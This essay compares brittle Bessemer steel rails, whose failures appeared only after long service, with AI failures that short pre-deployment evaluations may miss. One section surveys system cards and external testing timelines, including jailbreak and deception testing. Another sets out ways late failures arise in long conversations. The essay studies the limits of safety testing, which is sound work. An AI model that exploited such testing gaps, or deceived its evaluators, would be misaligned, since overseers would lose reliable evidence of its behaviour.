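# Brittle Bessemer rails and slow failures in AI systems: what short safety tests can miss

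## Bessemer rails, AI evaluations and the comparison between them

The Bessemer process, which the English inventor Henry Bessemer patented in 1856, makes steel by blowing air through molten pig iron, the high-carbon metal that comes out of a blast furnace. It was the first cheap way to make steel in bulk, and American railways bought much of the output as rails. Some of those rails broke under trains after years of service. According to a common account, the steel took up nitrogen from the air blast, which made it brittle over the years. Mills tested the rails when they were new, so the tests missed a weakness that had yet to develop, and the trouble ended when steelmakers turned to the open-hearth process, which does not blow air through the metal.

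One of these claims can be false even if the others are true. For instance, nitrogen could have made the steel brittle without causing many rails to break, and open-hearth rails could have broken less often for reasons unrelated to nitrogen.

Before releasing an AI model, the developer and a few outside organisations test it for days or weeks. People then use it for months, some of them in very long conversations or on tasks that run for days. A failure that appears only in extended use might get past the tests, as the brittleness of the rails supposedly did. The history of the rails is relevant here only if the common account of it is right and AI systems have failures that develop in a comparable way.

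### Two ways of making steel

Pig iron contains roughly 4% carbon, far too much for a rail, and both processes burn most of it out. *Rail Failures for the Trackman* (Davis, 1916), a manual for American track maintenance workers, describes how mills ran each process.

A Bessemer converter was a large pear-shaped vessel of steel and firebrick with holes in its bottom. Workers tilted it on its side, poured in 5 to 15 tons of molten iron, turned on the air and swung the vessel upright. The pressure of the air kept the metal from running out through the holes. Oxygen in the air burned the carbon, silicon and manganese in the iron, which gave off so much heat that the crew had to add scrap or steam to hold the temperature down. Fifteen tons of iron lost nearly three-quarters of a ton of carbon in under fifteen minutes. The crew judged progress by the flame at the mouth, which went from red to a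 blinding white and then dropped suddenly when the carbon was gone. The remaining metal was nearly pure iron, so they added spiegel, an alloy of iron and manganese that also contains carbon, to give the steel the composition they wanted.

About four-fifths of air is nitrogen, which passed through the metal along with the oxygen. In 1916 Davis could report only that steel often contained nitrogen and that its ill effects were under investigation.

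In an open-hearth furnace, the metal lay in a shallow basin under a brick roof while a gas flame passed over it. Chambers of stacked brick at each end absorbed heat from the waste gases and returned it to the incoming gas and air, and the crew reversed the flow about every twenty minutes. A batch, or "heat", of 40 to 100 tons took 8 to 12 hours, which was slow enough for the crew to take a sample, chill and break it, judge the carbon content from the broken face, and correct the batch. The furnace could also use scrap steel in any proportion, which Davis called its great economic advantage.

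Lime removes phosphorus from molten steel, but it also attacks the silica firebrick of an "acid" furnace lining, so removing phosphorus requires a "basic" lining of magnesite or dolomite. American Bessemer converters had acid linings, and phosphorus from the pig iron stayed in the steel. Most American open-hearth furnaces had basic linings. An American railway that switched from Bessemer to open-hearth rails therefore changed both the phosphorus and the nitrogen in its steel, which makes it harder to attribute the result to either one.

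### What a rail has to withstand

Carbon makes steel harder and stronger and, in the same measure, less able to stretch before it breaks. Rail steel held between 0.40% and 0.80% of it, depending on the size of the rail. Manganese removes oxygen and offsets the harm done by sulphur, so that the hot metal rolls without cracking. Phosphorus hardens steel even more than carbon does, but it leaves the metal brittle at ordinary temperatures. Davis reprinted the limits that the American Railway Engineering Association recommended in 1915:

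| Share of the steel, by weight | Bessemer rails | Open-hearth rails |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon, rails of 70 to under 85 lb per yard | 0.40–0.50% | 0.53–0.66% |
| Carbon, rails of 85 to 100 lb per yard | 0.45–0.55% | 0.62–0.75% |
| Manganese | 0.80–1.10% | 0.60–0.90% |
| Phosphorus, at most | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Silicon, at least | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The carbon and phosphorus rows are related because a mill could safely use more carbon when the steel contained little phosphorus. The extra carbon made the rail harder, so it wore more slowly.

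A rail must be both hard and tough. Every wheel grinds a little metal off the head, the upper part on which trains run, and hard steel resists this wear. Wheels with flat spots and badly balanced locomotive driving wheels also hammer the rail at each turn. Tough steel bends and absorbs these blows, where brittle steel would crack. Davis reported that on some railways, rails of the same weight and section failed three to five times as often in severe cold as in warm weather.

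Earlier materials had each met one of these demands and failed the other. Cast-iron rails were brittle. Wrought iron was ductile but soft and full of slag, and it wore so quickly that slivers of metal lay beside the track (Solano-Alvarez and Bhadeshia, 2024). *Steels for rails*, their paper, quotes a report from the 1850s in which the railway engineers Robert Stephenson and Joseph Locke complained that "destruction and not fair wear and tear results". The metallurgist Robert Mushet supplied the first steel rail, which contained about 0.25% carbon and was laid at Derby in early 1857. Bessemer rails had faults, but they were much better than the rails their first buyers were replacing. Steel rails came to last around ten times as long as iron ones and could carry heavier locomotives. Their price in the United States also fell, from about $100 a ton in 1873 to $18 in the 1890s.

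Embrittlement is a loss of toughness that makes steel crack under a blow that would once only have bent it. It can happen through strain ageing, in which nitrogen or carbon atoms move to defects in deformed steel. The drop test was the main acceptance test, which a batch of rails had to pass before the railway took delivery. Under the 1915 specifications, the mill dropped a 2,000-pound weight 16 to 18 feet onto a short length of new rail, which had to survive the first blow and stretch by a set amount without breaking. A transverse fissure is a crack that grows across the inside of the rail's head under traffic. It may stay invisible until the rail breaks, and Davis considered it the most dangerous failure a trackman faced.

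### Testing an AI system before release

The counterpart of the acceptance test is the pre-deployment evaluation, which tests an AI system before its release to users. Developers do most of this testing themselves and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers how much the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, its ability to automate AI research, its skill at cyberattacks and its alignment, meaning roughly whether it behaves as its developer intends. Other tests cover harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias.

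OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a similar range of tests. It includes jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, and some of these run over several turns of conversation. Other tests examine whether the model deceives users, whether it obeys restrictions and how it behaves in realistic work settings. One section forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. These evaluations therefore go beyond single questions, and some are already designed to resemble real use.

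Outside testers work to a tighter schedule. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November it received new versions close to the one planned for launch, which left a week to test them before it delivered its final report on 13 November. Over those 18 days, the testers ran question sets on biology, had the model carry out long laboratory-style workflows on a computer, tested whether it refused dangerous requests, and had virologists question it manually. OpenAI released the model four days after the final report.

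METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, has had access to models for similar periods. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR (2026) also had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, ran five tasks and did not try to judge the model's alignment. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used what it called a "minimal set of tasks", including 38 difficult software problems, and found them too few to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. These evaluations tested capability, chiefly in AI research, and were not designed to find out how a model behaves after a month of use.

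Some testing periods have been even shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists durations that developers and testers have disclosed. The British government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 that April. At the long end, METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks in 2025. An AI model compiled the list, miclchen spot-checked it, and many evaluations have no published duration, so it gives a range and not an average. The post also notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks, which is twice METR's 10 business days.

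In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now got days to test a model where they had once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Access also depends on goodwill and politics. In September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first Anthropic release for which the British institute got no early access. By October, the Trump administration had withdrawn its request that American developers keep new models from the institute until release, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

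Evaluators do not always test the version that users get. METR (2026) used an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 as the basis for its published remarks, which it had written by 23 September for publication on 9 November. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. Longer and deeper assessments have begun to appear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is based on a one-month assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for continuous assessment by outsiders who work inside the companies.

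All these figures measure calendar time, which is a poor guide to exposure, or how much something has been used. Engineers can measure a rail's exposure in tons carried and a chatbot's in conversations, or in turns within one conversation. In ten days a tester can run thousands of short sessions in parallel. But a ten-day test would miss a failure that appears only in the third week of a single task, however many copies of the model the tester runs.

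### Three meanings of a late failure

"It failed only after long service" can describe three quite different histories, and a short test misses each of them for a different reason.

The object itself may have changed since it was tested. If a rail's steel hardens with age, a blow that would have bent the rail when it was new breaks it later, even if no train has cracked it in the meantime. The numbers that make up a trained AI model stay fixed until the developer alters them, so a change of this kind would normally come from an update.

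Alternatively, damage may have accumulated. A transverse fissure grows slightly as wheels pass over it, while the steel around it does not deteriorate. Its growth depends on the number of loads rather than the time elapsed, so a cracked rail in a disused siding would not get closer to breaking. The nearest equivalent in an AI system would be a record that the model adds to and keeps reading, such as a long conversation or an agent's saved notes, in which early mistakes lead to later ones.

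Rare or new circumstances may also cause a late failure, even if neither the object nor its condition has changed. A rail that was always too brittle to withstand a flat wheel in a hard frost can lie safely in the track until the two coincide. A railway may put heavier locomotives on the line. Users may ask a model something that no tester thought of, or connect it to tools that did not exist when it was tested.

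The hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next interval given survival so far, helps to separate these cases. It rises with age if the steel is changing, and with use if a crack is growing. It stays flat if failure depends on rare conditions that occur at a steady rate, and the failure then looks late only because those conditions take time to occur. Suppose a model fails in one session out of 10,000, independently of earlier sessions. The chance that 1,000 test sessions show no failure is (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90%. A million sessions after release will then produce about 100 failures, although the model is no worse than on the day of the test. A slow-onset failure, in the strict sense, is absent or rare at first and becomes more likely with time or use, so this example does not qualify. New conditions are harder to classify. Heavier trains raise the hazard rate of every rail on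 the line, old or new, and in the accident figures that can look just like ageing.

An investigator can often tell the cases apart afterwards. If uncracked metal from a broken rail now shatters in a drop test that the same metal passed when new, the steel has changed. If the uncracked metal still passes and the break began at an old crack, damage had built up. If the metal passes and there was no crack, the likely cause is the blow, the load or the weather. For an AI system, the equivalent test is to take the version that failed, clear its history and repeat the input that triggered the failure. If it fails again, the original tests either did not cover that input or did not repeat it often enough. If it fails only with its history restored, the accumulated history caused the failure. If the version that was originally tested handles the same input and history correctly, an update probably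 caused the failure. Causes also combine, at least in steel. A brittle rail breaks from a smaller crack than a tough one does, and a cold night can break a cracked rail that would otherwise have lasted until spring.

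## The case that nitrogen made rails brittle with age

The common account holds only if the steel in a rail changed after the mill tested it. Its supporters can point to rails that broke many years after they were made. During the First World War, two Bessemer rails broke under a troop train on the Long Island Railroad and derailed it. According to *Report of the Engineer-Physicist*, an investigation of the accident, the brands on the rails showed they were rolled in March 1893, so the steel was more than twenty years old, though its age alone does not show why it broke.

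The strongest argument for blaming nitrogen is that it could keep making rails more brittle as they were used. Bessemer steel took in more nitrogen than open-hearth steel did, and much of it stayed dissolved after the rail cooled. When straightening and traffic deformed the steel, nitrogen atoms would have moved to the resulting defects, making the steel harder and less able to bend. Each new deformation would have repeated the process, so a rail that passed its tests when new could be brittle years later.

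### Nitrogen in the blow and in the cold rail

Where an air bubble touches molten iron, some nitrogen molecules split into single atoms, which dissolve in the metal. The amount of nitrogen that iron can dissolve is proportional to the square root of the nitrogen pressure (Sieverts' law). Air is about 78% nitrogen, and the square root of 0.78 is about 0.88, so iron can take up about 88% as much nitrogen from air as from the pure gas at the same pressure. In practice it takes up less, because the blow lasts only minutes and bubbles of carbon monoxide from the burning carbon carry some of the nitrogen out again. In an open-hearth furnace, by contrast, a layer of slag separates the metal from the flame.

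*Method of Improving the Aging Characteristics of Steel* (Werthebach and Wrede, 1965), a patent from the German steel company Hoesch, says that typical open-hearth steel contained 0.003% to 0.008% nitrogen and basic Bessemer steel 0.006% to 0.015%. (The patent prints 0.06%, presumably a slip for 0.006%.) *Metallurgy of Steel*, a textbook from about the time of the First World War, reports measurements as high as 0.027% in some early steel.

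Nitrogen figures for actual nineteenth-century rails are rare. Żak and Ropka (2024), in *Comparison of the quality of rail steel*, analysed four worn German rails and two new ones from the Polish works of ArcelorMittal:

| Rail | Carbon | Phosphorus | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dortmunder Union, 1875 | 0.17% | 0.105% | 0.0332% |
| Aachener Hütte, 1879 | 0.20% | 0.096% | 0.0121% |
| Phoenix, 1890s | 0.46% | 0.064% | 0.0051% |
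| Krupp, 1894 | 0.42% | 0.075% | 0.0112% |
| ArcelorMittal, standard grade, 2024 | 0.71% | 0.007% | 0.0070% |
| ArcelorMittal, heat-treated, 2024 | 0.79% | 0.011% | 0.0057% |

The European standard now allows at most 0.009% nitrogen. Three of the old rails exceed this, and the Dortmund rail has more than three times the limit, but the Phoenix rail contains less nitrogen than either of the new ones. Żak and Ropka could not be certain from the chemistry which process had made each rail. They suggested the basic Bessemer process for the Dortmund and Aachen rails because of the phosphorus, although the Dortmund rail is two years older than the 1877 patent on that process. Four German rails cannot represent the output of American mills with acid converters, but they do show that nitrogen varied widely between rails, so any harm it did would have varied too.

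Hot iron can dissolve far more nitrogen than cold iron. Werthebach and Wrede put the limit at 0.10% at 590°C, about 0.015% near 300°C, about 0.003% near 150°C and less than 0.001% at room temperature. Once a cooling steel holds more nitrogen than the limit, the surplus should separate out as iron nitride. But the nitrogen atoms have to move through solid metal to collect, and they move more slowly as the temperature falls. The inventors thought even the slowest cooling in a steelworks was too quick for this. The cold steel then holds more dissolved nitrogen than is stable, and some of it separates during long storage.

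### Pinned dislocations

Metal bends when layers of atoms slide over one another. The slip spreads across the crystal behind a moving dislocation, a line along which the atoms are out of their regular order. Moving this line takes much less force than sliding a whole layer at once. Bending the metal also creates new dislocations.

Nitrogen and carbon atoms are small enough to fit in the gaps between iron atoms, but only tightly. On one side of a dislocation the crystal is stretched and the gaps are wider, so atoms that reach it tend to stay. Nijhawan's *Temper-Brittleness*, a review from India's National Metallurgical Laboratory, describes how they form a cluster that holds the dislocation in place, called a Cottrell atmosphere after the physicist Alan Cottrell. Pulling the dislocation free of this cluster takes more force than keeping it moving afterwards. This explains why ordinary mild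 steel has a sharp yield point, at which it suddenly gives way and keeps stretching even if the load falls.

If someone stretches a bar of mild steel past its yield point, removes the load and immediately stretches it again, the sharp yield point disappears because the dislocations are free. If the bar rests long enough before the second stretch, nitrogen and carbon atoms reach the dislocations and the yield point returns at a higher stress. The welding research organisation TWI lists this as a symptom of strain ageing, along with lower ductility and a change in the temperature at which the steel becomes brittle (TWI's *Why nitrogen content must be half that of aluminium in steel*). Nijhawan noted that the loss of ductility often far exceeds the small increase in hardness.

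A stronger steel can be more brittle because steel under a rising load fails in whichever of two ways needs less stress. It either yields, which absorbs energy, or cleaves, which means that its crystals split along flat planes with little warning. As steel gets colder, the stress needed for yielding rises steeply, while the stress needed for cleavage changes much less. Below the temperature at which the two are equal, called the transition temperature, the steel breaks before it bends. Pinned dislocations raise the yield stress and therefore the transition temperature, so a steel that used to bend in a mild frost may now break in one. A notch or crack also raises the transition temperature, because the surrounding metal stops the steel at its tip from yielding freely.

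Nitrogen may also lower the stress at which iron breaks. Britain's National Physical Laboratory added small amounts of single elements to very pure iron. Nijhawan reports that in iron with 0.01% nitrogen, the dissolved nitrogen appeared to lower the breaking stress by weakening the boundaries between crystals. Phosphorus had a similar effect.

Cottrell's explanation was one of several when Nijhawan wrote in the 1950s. Some metallurgists attributed strain ageing to fine particles that formed in the deformed crystal, others to thin films of carbide around the grains or to patches of iron that changed their crystal structure under strain. Nijhawan found parts of the dislocation theory "highly speculative". TWI now presents pinning as the standard explanation. The argument that nitrogen made rails brittle doesn't depend on pinning, as long as nitrogen caused the ageing.

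### Nitrogen and phosphorus varied separately

Bessemer and open-hearth rails differed in both nitrogen and phosphorus. Imai and Ishizaki, in *Influence of Nitrogen on the Low Temperature Brittleness of Steel*, separated the effects of the two elements by making their own steels at Tohoku University in Japan. They melted electrolytically purified iron, added measured amounts of nitrogen and kept phosphorus below about 0.005% unless they were studying it. They forged the steel into bars, held the bars at 550°C for three hours and cooled them at 1°C a minute. They then broke small notched bars at different temperatures with the swinging hammer of a Charpy machine, where the loss of swing gives the energy absorbed. They defined the transition temperature as the temperature at which this energy was halfway between its high and low levels.

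In steel with 0.40% carbon, each 0.001% of added nitrogen raised the transition temperature by 7°C, up to a nitrogen content of about 0.008%. Above that, each 0.001% raised it by 3°C. An increase from 0.004%, typical of open-hearth steel, to 0.012%, roughly that of the Aachen rail, would therefore raise the transition temperature by 28 + 12 = 40°C.

For phosphorus, the increase was about 60°C per 0.1% in steel containing 0.010% nitrogen. The American limits of 1915 allowed Bessemer rails 0.06% more phosphorus than open-hearth rails. If the relation holds up to the Bessemer limit, that difference would add about 36°C, nearly the same as the nitrogen. Each element did more harm when the steel contained more of the other, so on these figures a rail high in both would have been worse than their separate effects suggest.

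Other experimenters also found that the elements acted together. Enzian (1951), in *Some Effects of Phosphorus and Nitrogen*, studied low-carbon steels and concluded that, with few exceptions, nobody could predict the effect of changing one element without knowing roughly how much of the other the steel contained. The German metallurgist Krüger compared basic Bessemer steels with open-hearth and electric-furnace steels before and after cold working. According to Nijhawan's summary, nitrogen and phosphorus had the most influence on ageing, and phosphorus alone seemed to have a greater effect than nitrogen alone. Winterton, in *Selection of Steels for the Avoidance of Brittle Failure*, a review for the Canadian government, likewise ranked phosphorus and carbon as the two elements that raised the transition temperature most, although nitrogen raised it too.

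So nitrogen can make steel brittle enough to matter on a winter railway. But the 40°C effect in the Japanese experiment was not due to age, because nobody had deformed the specimens or left them for years. They were brittle as soon as they had cooled, and a suitable test of a new rail could have detected that kind of brittleness. For the common account to be right, nitrogen must have made the steel *more* brittle after the mill tested it.

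### How quickly steel ages

The speed of strain ageing depends on how quickly nitrogen atoms reach the dislocations. The rate at which atoms spread through a solid follows the formula

D = D0 exp(−Q/RT)

where D is the diffusion coefficient, D0 is a constant for the two materials, Q is the energy an atom needs to jump from one gap to the next, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. In a time t, an atom travels a distance of roughly the square root of Dt.

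Researchers can measure these jumps by making a piece of iron vibrate. Each time the crystal stretches in one direction, the gaps along that direction widen and some dissolved atoms jump into them, which uses up energy and damps the vibration. In *Diffusion Coefficient of Carbon in Alpha-Iron*, Wert (1950) studied carbon in alpha-iron, the form iron takes at ordinary temperatures, from −35°C to 200°C. He found a D0 of 0.02 cm² per second and a Q of 20,100 calories per mole, or about 84 kJ. *Diffusion of Nitrogen in Iron* reports results for nitrogen from the same type of experiment. Nitrogen jumps more easily, with a typical Q of about 77 kJ per mole and a typical D0 of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ m² per second.

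At 20°C, T is 293 kelvin and Q/RT for nitrogen is 31.6, which gives a D of 9.5 × 10⁻²¹ m² per second. A reasonable distance to consider is 50 nanometres, since the dislocations in deformed iron may be about 100 nanometres apart. Dividing the square of that distance by D gives 260,000 seconds, or three days. The same calculation at other temperatures that track might reach, with Wert's constants for carbon alongside, gives these times:

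| Temperature of the steel | Nitrogen | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| −20°C | 15 months | 9 years |
| 0°C | 1 month | 6 months |
| 20°C | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| 40°C | 10 hours | 1½ days |

These figures are rough. Dislocations are farther apart in lightly deformed steel, and because time increases with the square of distance, nitrogen takes nine times as long to cross a gap three times as wide. Even then, it takes about a month at 20°C. A cold winter could delay the process, but the process would be complete by the following summer.

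This weakens the common account. A test that a mill carried out within hours of deforming the steel could have missed the effects of strain ageing. But the ageing would have finished within weeks, possibly before the railway laid the rail, so it cannot explain why a rail was sound for ten years and brittle in its twentieth unless something kept deforming the steel.

### Where fresh strain could come from

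Rails bend as they cool, so mills straightened them cold. A rail stays straight only if the steel yields, or deforms permanently, which leaves stresses inside it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Determination of Dynamic Fracture Toughness* (1987) studied these stresses in modern roller-straightened rails after a fracture had run a long way along the web, the upright part between head and foot.

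According to Winterton, cold work of only 1% to 2% could, in the worst cases, reduce the energy a steel absorbed in a Charpy test from a high value to about 15 foot-pounds (20 joules), a level that investigators had linked to brittle fractures in ships. Ageing then made the steel more brittle. Winterton also cites two bent plates from welded ships, each with a transition temperature 20°F (11°C) higher in the bent area than in the flat area.

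Straightening probably strained a rail less than this. The largest strain is at the top and bottom of the rail and equals half the rail's height divided by the radius of the bend. For a rail 130 mm high, a strain of 1% means a radius of 6.5 metres, so a press would have to push the rail down almost 2 cm over a span of one metre. More than a centimetre of that bend would remain after the rail sprang back. Few rails can have come off the cooling bed crooked enough to need this much correction. Straightening also happened only once, at the mill, so the ageing that followed would have ended early in the rail's life.

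Passing wheels are a better candidate because they can deform the rail repeatedly. All four of the old rails that Żak and Ropka examined had lost metal from the head, and the running surface had visibly flowed under traffic. Whenever the surface yields again, new dislocations form and nitrogen can pin them within days. Over years of traffic, this would make the steel near the surface steadily more brittle, as in the common account.

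It would not do the same to the rest of the rail. Wheel contact produces its largest strains near the running surface, and wear removes the most deformed metal. A passing train normally bends the web and foot elastically, so they return to their original shape and gain few new dislocations. A crack might start in a brittle surface layer and run into the metal below, but that would not mean the whole rail had become brittle. To test whether cracks started this way, an investigator would need to know where the breaks began.

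The amount of nitrogen available is another difficulty. Deformed iron may contain about 10¹⁴ metres of dislocation line per cubic metre. Placing one nitrogen atom at every atom-sized step along those lines would take only about 0.0001% of the steel's weight in nitrogen. A Bessemer rail had many times that amount, as did an open-hearth rail with 0.003%. The difference between the two steels would matter more where the metal had deformed heavily, because it can contain a hundred times as much dislocation line there.

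Nitrogen could also have embrittled the steel without any fresh strain, as the surplus left over from cooling slowly separated into nitride. The nitrogen atoms may have had farther to travel in this case. If they had to move a thousandth of a millimetre to reach the nearest particle, the formula gives a time of more than three years at 20°C. This version of the account best fits a decline over years in an undeformed rail.

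The case depends on how much nitrogen was still in solution once the rail was cold, and the evidence on that is less favourable. Werthebach and Wrede dealt with strip and wire no more than a few millimetres thick, whereas a rail is much thicker and cools more slowly. At 200°C, the formula gives nitrogen a diffusion distance of more than two thousandths of a millimetre in an hour. Much of the surplus nitrogen could therefore have separated before the rail left the mill. Imai and Ishizaki attributed most of the brittleness in their own bars to nitride that formed below about 300°C during cooling, and a rail embrittled in this way would have been brittle from the start.

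### Rail steel has more carbon

Most research on strain ageing concerns steel with less than about 0.2% carbon, because the demand for it came from makers of sheet and wire. Roth (2024), in *Steelworks*, explains that from 1945 customers increasingly wanted steel they could press or draw cold, which made ageing by nitrogen a much bigger problem than phosphorus for the basic Bessemer process. Two of the old German rails had as little carbon as these steels, but American Bessemer rails had 0.40% to 0.55% under the 1915 limits.

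Carbon matters because it changes the structure of the steel. Slowly cooled steel is part ferrite, which is nearly pure iron, and part pearlite, which consists of alternating thin plates of ferrite and cementite, a hard iron carbide. The proportion of pearlite increases with carbon until, at about 0.8%, the steel is all pearlite. Imai and Ishizaki tested steels with 0.03% to 0.85% carbon and found that nitrogen had a large effect on the transition temperature at low carbon, a small one at high carbon and almost none near 0.8%.

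Experiments with aluminium point to a similar limit. Aluminium combines with nitrogen to form a stable nitride, which takes the nitrogen out of solution and makes low-carbon steel much less prone to ageing. Nijhawan reported that above 0.5% carbon, adding aluminium to well-deoxidised steel made no significant difference to strain ageing or behaviour in the cold. If removing dissolved nitrogen does not help such a steel, nitrogen was probably not its main problem. American Bessemer rails were close to 0.5% carbon, and the heavier open-hearth rails were well above it.

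Bessemer rails therefore fell in the carbon range where nitrogen could still do some harm. A modern manufacturer had trouble with a component made of steel with a very similar carbon content, about 0.45%. The component distorted too much after cold working and straightening, and it cracked when workers straightened it again after hardening. This happened only with certain batches of electric-furnace steel, which can be high in nitrogen. Topper and Yu (1992), in *The Effect of Nitrogen on the Mechanical Properties*, compared batches at each stage of manufacture. Nitrogen made no significant difference to the steel just after hot rolling. After cold working, strength and distortion both increased with nitrogen, and the high-nitrogen batches were less ductile. They concluded that strain ageing at low temperature was the likely cause.

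This is the best laboratory support for the common account. The steel had about as much carbon as a Bessemer rail, seemed normal when new, and became worse only after deformation. But the trouble began when the factory cold-worked the steel, not after years of use, so the account still lacks evidence that ordinary use has the same effect.

Steel with more carbon can age without much help from nitrogen. *The Influence of Steel Composition on the Strain Ageing Response* (Jones, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, examined cold-drawn wire made entirely of pearlite. Drawing deforms the cementite plates so severely that some of the cementite dissolves, and the carbon it releases appears to collect at dislocations. Jones could only suggest this mechanism because the carbon measurements were subject to large errors, but other researchers had also reported it. Drawing had stretched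 some of the wire to more than seven times its original length, a far greater deformation than most of a rail undergoes. If anything similar happened in the worn surface of a rail, it would have affected Bessemer and open-hearth steel alike, since both contained plenty of carbon.

### When metallurgists came to blame nitrogen

When Bessemer rails were still new, chemists already knew that steel contained nitrogen. A. H. Allen published measurements in about 1880, and others later confirmed them, but nitrogen's effect on steel was harder to establish. In 1906 Hjalmar Braune blamed it for the brittleness of Bessemer rails and proposed nitrogen limits for steels with different uses. According to Enzian, the paper received little support, and critics attacked the Jernkontoret, the Swedish ironmasters' association, for publishing it.

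The doubts were reasonable at the time. *Metallurgy of Steel* cites Braune's work as exhaustive and says that most investigators considered nitrogen extremely harmful. But it warns that measurements varied so much between laboratories that readers should accept any conclusion "with every reserve". Another early handbook, *Composition and Heat-Treatment of Steel*, describes gases and oxides as "just beginning to be recognized as among the most harmful things in steel". It calls Bessemer steel the weakest kind because of the air blast, but it blames oxygen most, followed closely by hydrogen and nitrogen. Its evidence for oxygen came from blisters on thin sheets, which have little to do with broken rails.

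Braune claimed that nitrogen made rails brittle, not that they lost toughness over the years. The idea of ageing developed later, mainly through work on other products. In 1932 Graham proposed grading steels by how readily they became brittle or hard, and a long programme of experiments followed. Metallurgists still suspected oxygen, because the treatments that removed it also stopped the ageing. They realised only later that those treatments also bound nitrogen. Cottrell presented the theory of pinned dislocations in the late 1940s, and by 1951 Enzian wrote that metallurgists generally recognised nitrogen as important. The claim that nitrogen slowly embrittled Victorian rails therefore relies on a mid-twentieth-century explanation that nobody had tested on rails of that period as they aged.

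No published study seems to have measured the toughness of the same rails when new and again after long service. Parsons compared Canadian rails rolled in different years between 1951 and 1962, so a change in how the mill made its steel could look like an effect of age. Żak and Ropka compared worn nineteenth-century rails with new modern ones, which differ from them in almost every way.

A laboratory could still run an approximate test on a preserved Bessemer rail. It could cut specimens from the head, web and foot, reheat half of them to undo any ageing, and compare how much energy the heated and unheated specimens absorbed before breaking. If the unheated specimens were much more brittle, the steel had probably aged, but if the difference appeared only in the head, traffic would be the likely cause. Reheating also changes the size of the crystals in the steel, which affects toughness, so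 the laboratory would have to match the original rate of cooling as closely as it could.

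## The case that phosphorus, poor ingots and heavier trains broke the rails

American engineers who investigated broken rails between about 1905 and 1912 blamed phosphorus, badly cast ingots and heavier trains, and argued about how much each mattered. They said little about nitrogen or ageing. If they were right, many rails were already poor when they left the mill and could have broken without the steel changing afterwards.

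The argument arose from a change in the rails the mills would sell. A correspondent in the United States, who took the railways' side, described the change in a Russian railway journal in 1908. The railways had come to want rails with 0.65% carbon, 1.1% to 1.3% manganese and no more than 0.06% phosphorus. In 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan organised the United States Steel Corporation, the "steel trust", which took over most of the large rail mills. Around 1903 the trust began to refuse orders for rails of the composition the railways wanted, and then refused to guarantee any of its rails. It raised the phosphorus limit to 0.10% and, to compensate, cut carbon to about 0.5% and manganese to between 0.8% and 1.1%.

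The higher limit was less new than the correspondent implied. Some buyers had already set a limit of 0.10% for rails in 1878, according to the Bureau of Standards' bibliography *Effect of Sulphur and Phosphorus on Iron and Steel* (1920). English buyers were stricter. Richards (1907) wrote in *Discussions Of Mr. Colby's Paper on Comparison of American and Foreign Rail-Specifications* that English makers had until recently agreed to a limit of 0.06%. As their ores got worse, they asked for 0.08%, but the engineers who bought the rails would accept no more than 0.07%.

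### Phosphorus from the ore

A phosphorus atom takes the place of an iron atom in the crystal and distorts the rows of atoms around it. Dislocations then need more force to move, which raises the transition temperature. Engineers of the time called the resulting steel "cold-short".

At Imai and Ishizaki's figure of about 60°C per 0.1%, an increase in phosphorus from 0.06% to 0.10% would raise the transition temperature by roughly 24°C, so a steel that had become brittle at −10°C would do so at about 14°C. Unlike nitrogen atoms, phosphorus atoms hardly move in cold steel, so the brittleness they cause is present as soon as the rail has cooled and does not get worse with age.

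The air blast in a converter burned some phosphorus, but the oxide was unstable in contact with molten iron unless lime bound it in the slag. The slag in an acid converter was mostly silica, which does not hold the oxide, so the phosphorus returned to the metal. Its concentration even rose slightly because the iron lost carbon. Pig iron with 0.096% phosphorus that loses 4% of its weight as carbon ends up with 0.10%.

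The ore therefore had to be low in phosphorus. A blast furnace passes nearly all the phosphorus in the ore into the pig iron, and making one ton of pig iron takes about 1.55 tons of ore that is 60% iron. A limit of 0.10% phosphorus in the rail thus required ore with no more than about 0.06%, and a limit of 0.06% required ore with less than 0.04%. Relining the converters with basic brick would not have helped, because the basic Bessemer process got much of its heat from burning phosphorus and needed pig iron containing around 2% phosphorus.

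Phosphorus alone may not have made the new rails much more brittle, because the mills had reduced the carbon, which, like phosphorus, raises the transition temperature. The Russian journal's correspondent complained that rails of the new composition flaked and wore quickly on curves, as one would expect of softer steel. In a report that the American Society of Civil Engineers (1910) reprinted, a railway engineers' committee similarly complained that mills kept carbon and manganese near the lower limits because that was the easiest way to pass the drop test, and that the resulting rails generally wore badly. The committee proposed a sliding scale, under which a Bessemer mill would add 0.035% carbon for every 0.01% by which its phosphorus averaged below 0.08%. A mill averaging 0.06% phosphorus would then have made its heavier rails with 0.52% to 0.62% carbon.

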